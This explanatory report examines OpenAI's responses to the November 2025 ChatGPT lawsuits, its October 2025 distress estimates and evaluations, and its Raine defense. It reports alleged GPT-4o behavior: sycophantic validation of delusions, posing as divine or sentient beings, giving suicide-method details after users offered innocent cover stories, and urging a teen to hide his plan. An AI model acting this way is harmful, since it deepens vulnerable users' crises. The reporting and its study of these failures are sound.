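# How OpenAI answered the seven ChatGPT lawsuits of November 2025

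## The seven lawsuits and OpenAI's first statement

On November 6, 2025, four bereaved families and three people who say they lived through a breakdown sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the four suicides and three mental health crises. Two legal organizations filed the suits: the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that opened in 2021, and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group in Washington. They filed four suits (Shamblin, Fox, Madden and Brooks) in Los Angeles Superior Court and three (Lacey, Enneking and Irwin) in San Francisco Superior Court. In a short statement to the press that day, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", said it was reviewing the filings, and described its work on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

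In October 2024, the two organizations had brought what they describe as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over the chatbot app Character.AI. The Tech Justice Law Project then helped another law firm, Edelson PC, prepare Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed that case on August 26, 2025. The project has since left the case, according to the plaintiffs' petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court proceeding that now joins Raine to the seven suits.

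### The plaintiffs

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) described all seven cases in its press release on the day of filing. Its accounts are allegations, and OpenAI had not yet answered any of them.

Zane Shamblin, 23, had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died in July 2025, at the end of a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. His parents allege that the chatbot's replies encouraged him for months to ignore his family and romanticized his death on the last night. Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia, died in early June. His father alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about a method of suicide, answering one question only after he gave an innocent reason for asking.

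Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, asked ChatGPT what it would take for a human reviewer to report a conversation to the authorities. ChatGPT replied that this was rare and usually happened only for imminent and specific plans. His mother alleges that he then typed out such a plan and waited for hours in August for help that never came. Joseph Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, used ChatGPT to plan a nature sanctuary with his wife, Jennifer Fox. She alleges that it began to answer as a sentient being named "SEL" and fed his delusions about time and reality. He stopped using ChatGPT, went into hospital, started using it again, and stopped again before he died.

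Allan Brooks, 48, runs a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, and within weeks he believed he had found a new mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured each time, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case. He stopped believing the theory after he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which rated its chances of being true at close to zero. Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, first used ChatGPT for writing and translation, then asked it spiritual questions. She alleges that it then posed as divine beings, praised her for quitting her job and advised her to overdraw her bank account, and that she ended up facing bankruptcy and eviction. Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT's praise for his theory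 of faster-than-light travel led him into delusion. By May 2025 he needed inpatient care for mania and psychosis.

Outsiders can check some of these accounts more fully than others. In the Shamblin case, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more for their CNN report, *You're not rushing. You're just ready*. They found that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him and gave a hotline number that night only after about four and a half hours. But they also found that one reply in June had urged him to call the national suicide line, and that a few on the last night suggested he might change his mind.

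Steven Adler, an independent investigator, ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers (programs that label text) on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 replies from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 83 percent of the replies for excessive validation and more than 85 percent for unwavering agreement. The rates differed in other conversations, but this is still better evidence than a handful of quotations. For most of the other plaintiffs, the public had only the excerpts their lawyers chose.

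### The theory

All seven suits target GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Altman moved up the launch to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers. Two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of the launch. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

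Brooks's lawyers also write that a document OpenAI published with its next model, GPT-5, "suggests" that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, recording one answer to each, and had given it a perfect score on self-harm instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on whole conversations. If that inference is right, the company had tested GPT-4o in a setting quite unlike the long exchanges in these cases.

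The rest of the plaintiffs' theory concerns GPT-4o's design. By default, the model kept details from past conversations. It wrote in the first person with apparent sympathy, and it tended to agree with and praise its users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking, and that it could have stopped dangerous conversations, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. They can cite OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI said it had withdrawn the update.

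I'd be wrong to call the fit between early release and later harm a tight one.

In their petition, the plaintiffs date the deaths and injuries to April 2025 or later, almost a year after the launch. Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 without trouble, and his lawyers link his crisis to the April update and to a stronger memory feature from the same month. The Shamblins say their son's chats changed earlier, in late 2024. A rushed week of testing in May 2024 might explain why OpenAI missed a danger, but the plaintiffs need the later changes to the model to explain why the trouble began when it did.

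The complaints also share much of their text. Brooks's lawyers write that his tragedy "was not a glitch", and the same sentence appears in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Irwin and, nearly word for word, in the Raine complaint. Parts of Brooks's complaint describe the loss of "her job and apartment", and one line names him "Allan Madden", so his lawyers evidently copied passages from Hannah Madden's complaint. Each plaintiff must still prove what happened to one particular person, but these errors do not refute a theory about a product that all seven people used.

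### The claims

The suits center on product liability, the law that holds makers responsible for injuries their defective products cause. Much of it is strict liability, which means a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

A design defect claim alleges that the product was unsafe as designed. Brooks's lawyers invoke both of California's tests: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, and whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A failure to warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users of a risk it knew or should have known about, here the risk of psychological dependence. The plaintiffs also bring both claims as negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have.

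The four families also sue for wrongful death, which covers the survivors' own losses, and bring claims that the dead could have brought had they lived. They accuse OpenAI of assisting suicide, which is a crime in California. Because these are civil suits, the families use the criminal statute to support their negligence claims, under a rule called negligence per se that lets a breach of a safety law count as evidence of carelessness. Only the Shamblins also allege manslaughter, and they are the first plaintiffs to do so against OpenAI and Altman, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

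The plaintiffs' unfair competition claim rests on California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, in effect practiced psychotherapy without a license. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), called this claim unconventional and the theories in the Shamblin case untested.

The plaintiffs want money and court orders. The Shamblins ask that ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about suicide or self-harm and that OpenAI alert the user's emergency contacts. Brooks asks for clear warnings and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. His lawyers also anticipate a defense based on OpenAI's terms of use. By their account, the terms require arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. They argue that the sign-up page hides the terms and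 that a court should not enforce them.

### What OpenAI said

Kuznia and colleagues printed the fullest version of OpenAI's statement, which the company gave to CNN. OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the day's filings "to understand the details". It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognize signs of distress, calm conversations and steer people toward real-world help. It added that it was still strengthening ChatGPT's responses, "working closely with mental health clinicians". Ortutay's Associated Press report of November 7, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025), carried only the expression of sympathy and the promise to review the filings.

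OpenAI expressed sympathy without conceding fault, and few companies would concede anything on the day of a lawsuit. Its promise to review the filings was just as ordinary. But OpenAI already knew about at least one case, because Brooks had written to its support staff before he sued and had offered them full transcripts. After several emails, a support agent replied that his experience pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". A support agent does not set a company's legal position, and a failed safeguard is not automatically a design defect. Even so, the agent conceded more in that email, as quoted by Brooks's lawyers, than OpenAI did in anything it told the press in November.

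OpenAI gave the press two versions of its sentence about distress. Information Age's *OpenAI faces lawsuits over ChatGPT suicides* reports that a spokesperson told The Guardian, "We train ChatGPT to recognise and respond to signs of mental or emotional distress". Because this is in the present tense, a reader could take it as a description of ChatGPT at the time of the deaths. The version given to CNN is about the October update, which came after Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking had died and after Brooks and Irwin had fallen ill. The update can reassure people who use ChatGPT now, but neither it nor the continuing work with clinicians has any bearing on what GPT-4o wrote to the people in these suits.

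OpenAI did not say whether the plaintiffs quote the chats fairly or whether GPT-4o was defective, and the suits will depend on both questions. The quotations may not be representative, since the logs run to thousands of pages and, in Shamblin's case, include replies urging him to seek help. Training a model to recognize distress does not settle whether it was defective, because the legal tests concern how the product performed.

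The company also said nothing about cause, the point on which the seven suits differ most. Brooks reports no history of mental illness. Shamblin had struggled before, Enneking turned to ChatGPT partly to cope with suicidal thoughts, and Ceccanti had stopped using it by the time he died. These differences give OpenAI more room to dispute cause in some cases than in others, though they don't rule out that ChatGPT made things worse.

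The company had used similar wording in August, when the Raines sued. A spokesperson extended "our deepest sympathies to the Raine family" and said OpenAI was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In another statement, quoted in Newser's *Landmark Suit Blames ChatGPT for Teen's Death*, the company said ChatGPT's safeguards include directing people to crisis helplines. It also offered the Shamblins its "deepest sympathies" by name in a statement to CBS News.

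The larger difference is that OpenAI's November statement to CNN did not repeat an earlier admission about its safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most", which, as quoted by Brooks's lawyers, acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. That admission closely fits the Shamblin case, in which hours of chat passed before a hotline number appeared. In the November statement, OpenAI described an improvement it had already made.

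Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told CNN that economic pressure had led OpenAI to "put profits over safety" and that Shamblin's death was no accident. In the press release, he accused the company of designing GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users" and releasing it without the safeguards needed to protect them. OpenAI's press statement addressed neither charge. The company gave a detailed defense later that month in its answer to the Raine complaint. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that answer on November 25.

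## OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress

On October 27, 2025, ten days before the seven suits were filed, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. The estimates appeared in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post that mainly announced improvements in how ChatGPT answers people in distress. By then OpenAI already faced the Raine case and had spent two months publishing admissions and plans on the same subject.

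### From August to October 2025

A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

That summer OpenAI began to describe failures in public. In a post introducing break reminders for long sessions, it wrote that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In a fuller post on August 26, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admitted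 that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

OpenAI wrote in its August post that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Joshua Enneking's mother says in her complaint that ChatGPT had told him reviewers might report an imminent and specific plan. If the policy was already in force when he asked, that answer was wrong for a plan to harm only himself.

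In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's and be notified if ChatGPT detected acute distress. OpenAI also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer on a problem before answering and followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. A network of more than 250 physicians and a new council on well-being and AI advised the company. OpenAI released the parental controls in September. In October, the council was criticized for having no suicide prevention expert, according to an Ars Technica article that aggregoctt reposted as *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

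On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The post of October 27 was largely a report on that update.

### The estimates

OpenAI published each prevalence estimate only as percentages, one of users active in a given week and one of messages. The numbers of people below are the user percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users that Altman had announced earlier in October. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* uses the same calculation.

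| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning, thinking or intent (defined differently for users and messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

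OpenAI's two suicide figures measure different things. The share of users covers people whose conversations included explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

The rows also can't be added to get a total, because some users showed more than one sign, such as suicidal intent together with emotional attachment, and OpenAI counted them in each category. The three rows sum to almost 3 million, but there could be as few as 1.2 million people if the categories overlapped completely. Because the percentages are rounded, the published 0.07 percent could mean anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000 people.

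These figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses, so they might include a novelist drafting a scene and will leave out a person in danger who asks only for help with a spreadsheet.

### Counting something rare

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly because the conversations it was looking for are so rare.

Suppose that 500 out of 1,000,000 users are in a crisis, a true rate of 0.05 percent. A detector catches 80 percent of them, or 400 people. It also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of the other users, or about 300 people. In total it flags about 700 users, or 0.07 percent, which is 40 percent above the true rate. If the false alarm rate rose to 0.06 percent, the total would rise to about 1,000, even though the number of users in crisis had not changed.

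The 0.07 percent figure could also be too low. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half of 1,400 real cases would also flag 700 people, and 0.07 percent would then be half the true rate.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged a tradeoff between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds). It said it had to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It published neither rate for its detector and did not say whether it had corrected its estimates for the detector's errors, so readers cannot tell from the post whether 560,000 is too high or too low.

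Clinicians who spoke to the New York Times suspected that OpenAI was understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They were responding to Altman's remark that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. They said the people most vulnerable to ChatGPT's constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population. Both this estimate and OpenAI's 0.07 percent could be right, because the estimate covers people who might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of an emergency in a single week.

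### What the estimates cannot settle

OpenAI's estimates are not directly comparable with national statistics, which come from surveys that asked Americans about a whole year, while OpenAI looked for what users around the world happened to type in one week. Platformer noted that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6 percent of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, both far above OpenAI's 0.15 percent.

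The yearly share of users showing suicidal intent would be 0.15 percent if the same people did so every week, and 7.8 percent if entirely different people did so each week and the user base stayed constant. OpenAI did not publish how many people recur from week to week, so the estimates are compatible with any yearly share in between.

The figures also don't measure whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at night, and the count would include them even if ChatGPT helped them all. It would also include anyone who became worse because of what ChatGPT wrote, as the plaintiffs allege. Researchers would need to follow users over time, or compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, to tell the two groups apart.

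OpenAI's estimates describe its traffic in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 was the default model. The seven suits concern GPT-4o and events that had mostly ended by August. Plaintiffs can use the size of the estimates to argue that harm was foreseeable, but OpenAI published no equivalent figures for the spring and summer, when the plaintiffs say the damage occurred.

### How OpenAI tested the new model

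The rest of the post covered how well ChatGPT responded. OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area, and it called replies that fell short of them "undesired". It then measured the October model in three ways.

| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated score on hard cases, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired responses in live traffic |
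|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' test is the most relevant to the lawsuits because it was the only one that involved GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations and compared the new model's replies with those of older ones. They judged the new model clearly better, with 39 percent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not publish the rates it used to calculate its reductions. If GPT-4o had failed in 50 of 100 hard cases, the new model would still have failed in about 30, compared with about 6 if GPT-4o had failed in 10.

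The clinicians also agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called fair reliability. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Reasonable experts can differ over what to tell someone in crisis, and the disagreement doesn't erase an improvement of this size, but it makes the percentages of "undesired" responses less reliable than they look.

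OpenAI based the automated scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement from the same day, adds that language models did the grading and that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. That choice of cases explains the low starting score of 27 percent. It also exaggerates the improvement, since almost any new model will do better on questions chosen because the old one got them wrong.

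The supplement's results for mental health (0.273 to 0.926) and emotional reliance (0.507 to 0.976) match those in the blog post, where OpenAI described them as compliance with its "desired behavior". In the supplement, the same scores measure only whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and a reply can meet that standard and still give poor help. For self-harm, the supplement gives two results, 0.874 to 0.933 for conversations about intent and 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions. Neither matches the blog post's 77 to 91 percent, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

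Some readers took the scores for failure rates in everyday use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* said that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time, apparently by subtracting 91 from 100. OpenAI had said that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's estimates for live traffic are closer to what the public wants to know, but the company disclosed less about them. Their baseline is the August 15 version of GPT-5, not GPT-4o, and they depend on the same difficult task of detecting rare conversations. OpenAI gave no absolute rate for before or after the update.

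A rough comparison suggests that the automated measures showed a larger improvement over GPT-4o than the clinicians found. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. With the further 65 percent reduction reported in October, the new model would give about a quarter as many poor responses as GPT-4o. The clinicians found about three-fifths as many. These results don't contradict each other, because the clinicians reviewed different, harder conversations. But the clinicians' figure is safer to quote for GPT-4o, because they compared the two models directly.

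OpenAI also addressed reliability in long conversations, a weakness it had conceded in August. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. If that holds in ordinary use, it is a real improvement over the kind of breakdown alleged in the Shamblin case.

### The demand for proof

Steven Adler, whose analysis of Brooks's chats had appeared earlier in October, had worked at OpenAI for four years. He left as a safety researcher, publicly warning that AI labs were racing ahead without adequate safety methods, according to Fortune (2025). In an October 28 essay in the New York Times, he responded to Altman's recent claim that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow adult content on ChatGPT. Adler answered, "Prove it," as quoted in Tangermann's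 *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. He called the prevalence data a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had released them without rates from earlier months.

That objection is hard to answer. A single estimate cannot show whether distress among users was rising or falling, and fewer bad replies would not mean that fewer people were in trouble. Adler had also warned, as Raicu recalled in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. That warning applies better to the claimed improvements than to the prevalence estimates, since a company interested only in its image would be unlikely to publish a figure that newspapers could report as a million suicidal users a week.

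On November 3, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, published a broader critique (Georgetown Law, 2025). They complained that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, or committed to regular updates, and that it had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these. They also doubted the clinicians' independence and suspected that OpenAI had consulted them only after training the model. That suspicion may be too harsh, since OpenAI lists writing ideal responses among the clinicians' tasks, and such responses are natural training material. But their doubt about independence stands, because the clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network and the company published only a summary of their ratings.

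Platformer found a flaw in an example OpenAI had chosen to showcase. In it, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that the user deserves human connection, but then asks what makes talking with it feel easier or better, which is an odd question to ask someone already too attached to a chatbot.

### Tests from outside the company

Independent testers could not check the live traffic, but they could test the models. When GPT-5 came out, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave it more than 350 prompts. GPT-5 suggested talking to another human half as often as o3, an older OpenAI model, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. In one case the team told it they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen, and it gave 710 words of advice without mentioning another person. OpenAI used a slightly later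 version, from August 15, as its baseline, but the result fits the company's view that there was much to improve and suggests that replacing GPT-4o in August had not solved the problem.

A laboratory at MIT judged OpenAI's newer model more favorably, finding it significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, according to the New York Times article *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, carried by the MIT Media Lab. The lab had earlier collaborated with OpenAI on a study of heavy users, but its result is still the best outside support for the direction of the October claims.

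Real conversations looked worse in an analysis of chat logs described in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, March 2026), which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The logs came from people who had experienced delusions, so they help show how such conversations go wrong but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

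The most extensive test came in October 2026 from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a group at the children's advocacy nonprofit Common Sense Media. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT that August. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. They triggered alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

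OpenAI disputed the result. A spokesperson said the testing did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work, because linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The delay could explain some of the missing alerts but not the missed referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT writes to the teenager. However, testers chose these prompts, so one in four is not a failure rate for ordinary traffic, and neither was OpenAI's 9 percent.

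### No newer estimate

In October 2025, Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI appears to have published no new prevalence estimates by December 2026, though it has continued to report improvements. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), dated May 14, reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent in internal tests. It again omitted the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. The company also called the dangerous cases "rare" without giving a figure.

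OpenAI's first report on teenage users, released on October 7, 2026, covered how long they used ChatGPT. They averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours straight, Geo News reported, with no mention of rates of distress. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. At the October 2025 rate of 0.15 percent, more than 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, but OpenAI has given the public no way to know whether that rate still applies.

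## The defense OpenAI filed in the Raine case, November 2025

On November 25, 2025, nineteen days after the seven suits were filed, OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint in the older Raine case. It was the company's first detailed defense against a claim that ChatGPT had contributed to a suicide. OpenAI's lawyers called Adam Raine's death "a tragedy" but wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). They also argued that Adam had broken the rules for using ChatGPT, that OpenAI's terms had warned him against relying on its output, and that a federal statute, Section 230, barred the claims.

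Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

### The companion post and the sealed chats

OpenAI published a blog post the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In it, the company promised to start from the facts, argue its case respectfully, take care with private information, and keep improving its technology whatever happened in court. It expressed sympathy for the Raines' "unimaginable loss", but said that it had to answer serious allegations and that its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

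In a note at the end, OpenAI said it was still reviewing "new legal filings." Sky News' *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* (2025) took these to be the seven suits. If so, OpenAI's public position on them had not changed since November 6.

OpenAI objected in the post that the Raines' original complaint quoted only "selective portions" of the chats. It had given the court the transcripts under seal and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited openly. That is a reasonable way to treat a dead teenager's private messages, but it kept outsiders from checking either side's quotations against the full transcripts. On December 17, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. The family's choice considerably weakens the privacy argument, since the privacy at stake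 is mostly Adam's and theirs.

The two sides had already clashed over privacy in October, when OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. OpenAI could have had a legitimate purpose, because some mourners might have known about Adam's state of mind, but asking for every attendee was a very broad way to find them.

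In the December update, OpenAI said its principles included "only seeking information that's relevant to the case". The company did not mention the memorial or say it had dropped the request. California's rules already limit each side to seeking relevant material and define relevance broadly, so the assurance added little to what the law required.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

OpenAI based its argument about cause largely on what Adam had told ChatGPT. Its lawyers wrote that, by his own account, he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used the product. They also pointed to his medication. They said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and they cited messages in which he said that people close to him had ignored his cries for help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites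 Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reported that the lawyers also questioned the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death.

Edelson replied that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT gave him "a pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note, according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also addresses the point about ignored cries for help, alleging that Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If the complaint quotes ChatGPT fairly, OpenAI will struggle to blame the people around Adam for missing a warning that its own product told him to hide.

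The 100 referrals are hard to judge without knowing how many chances ChatGPT had to make them. Fortune (2025), citing the family's complaint, reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If ChatGPT made each of the 100 referrals in response to a different flagged message, it pointed Adam toward help in about 27 percent of those cases. This comparison is rough because not every flagged message called for a hotline, and ChatGPT may have made some referrals in response to messages that the system missed. But OpenAI's count is consistent with the family's claim that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not.

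California law on suicide and causation goes back to Duniway's opinion in *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 appeal by a widow and her children who alleged that the defendants' threats and accusations had driven Justin Tate to kill himself. The court distinguished intentional harm from negligence. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Negligent defendants have more protection, under a rule in a jury instruction quoted in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978). The suicide breaks the chain of causation if the victim understood what suicide meant and had the power to refrain, but the defendant may be liable if the negligence produced an "uncontrollable impulse".

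That rule is probably the strongest part of OpenAI's position. Its lawyers can argue that months of questions and planning show that Adam Raine understood the act and could have stopped. The family would need medical evidence that he could not, and evidence that ChatGPT helped bring him to that state. The amended complaint offers a start by alleging that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. However, heavier use could be a result of his decline as well as a cause.

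Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Even if he proves this, the family may not qualify for the easier rule in *Tate*, because a company can want to keep users talking without wanting them to suffer.

The family's stronger argument against applying the rule is their allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help with the suicide, as well as worsening his state of mind. A company can hardly treat suicide as an unrelated, intervening event when its safeguards exist to prevent it. The *Grant* instruction also covers only a "negligent wrong", and the Raines sue in strict liability too, so a judge would have to decide whether the same test applies to those claims.

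Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause and a product can injure someone who was already unwell. His history matters more to how much of the harm a jury attributes to ChatGPT. A jury can also assign a share of fault to people outside the case, under the instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*. OpenAI could argue that those who ignored Adam's cries for help share the fault, but it would have to show that particular people were at fault, and a teenager's remark to a chatbot is weak evidence of that.

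### Misuse and the rules for users

OpenAI's lawyers attributed the death partly to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". They cited three rules: minors need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they argued that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings.

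Edelson found it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested the kind of innocent explanation Adam used.

To establish the misuse defense in California, OpenAI must prove more than a broken rule. Under jury instruction CACI 1245, quoted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the misuse must have been "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The jury must also conclude that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. Before the burden shifts to OpenAI, the family must produce some evidence that Adam used ChatGPT in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* give this sequence for design defect claims, and those in Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict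 Liability* give it for failure to warn.

It is hard to see how OpenAI could meet that standard. It forbids using ChatGPT for self-harm, so it has evidently considered that possibility. According to TIME, OpenAI's guidelines in July 2022 required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. The company's systems were also flagging Adam's messages before he died. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) says the Raines expect to prove that deaths like Adam's were inevitable, but reasonable foreseeability is enough to defeat the defense.

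OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many users show suicidal intent also makes such use look far from extraordinary. The estimate came six months after Adam's death, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI could have found out earlier than of what it knew in April.

The amended complaint also contrasts OpenAI's rules for users with its instructions to the model. On May 8, 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the old refusal rule. It told ChatGPT to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation", but still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

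There is a decent case for the change, since a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. But OpenAI can't easily call these conversations an unforeseeable use when it instructed ChatGPT to stay in them. Its better, narrower argument is that it wanted ChatGPT to keep talking with people like Adam but did not foresee that he would disguise a request for dangerous information. Even that is doubtful, because users had been inventing cover stories to get around chatbots' refusals for years.

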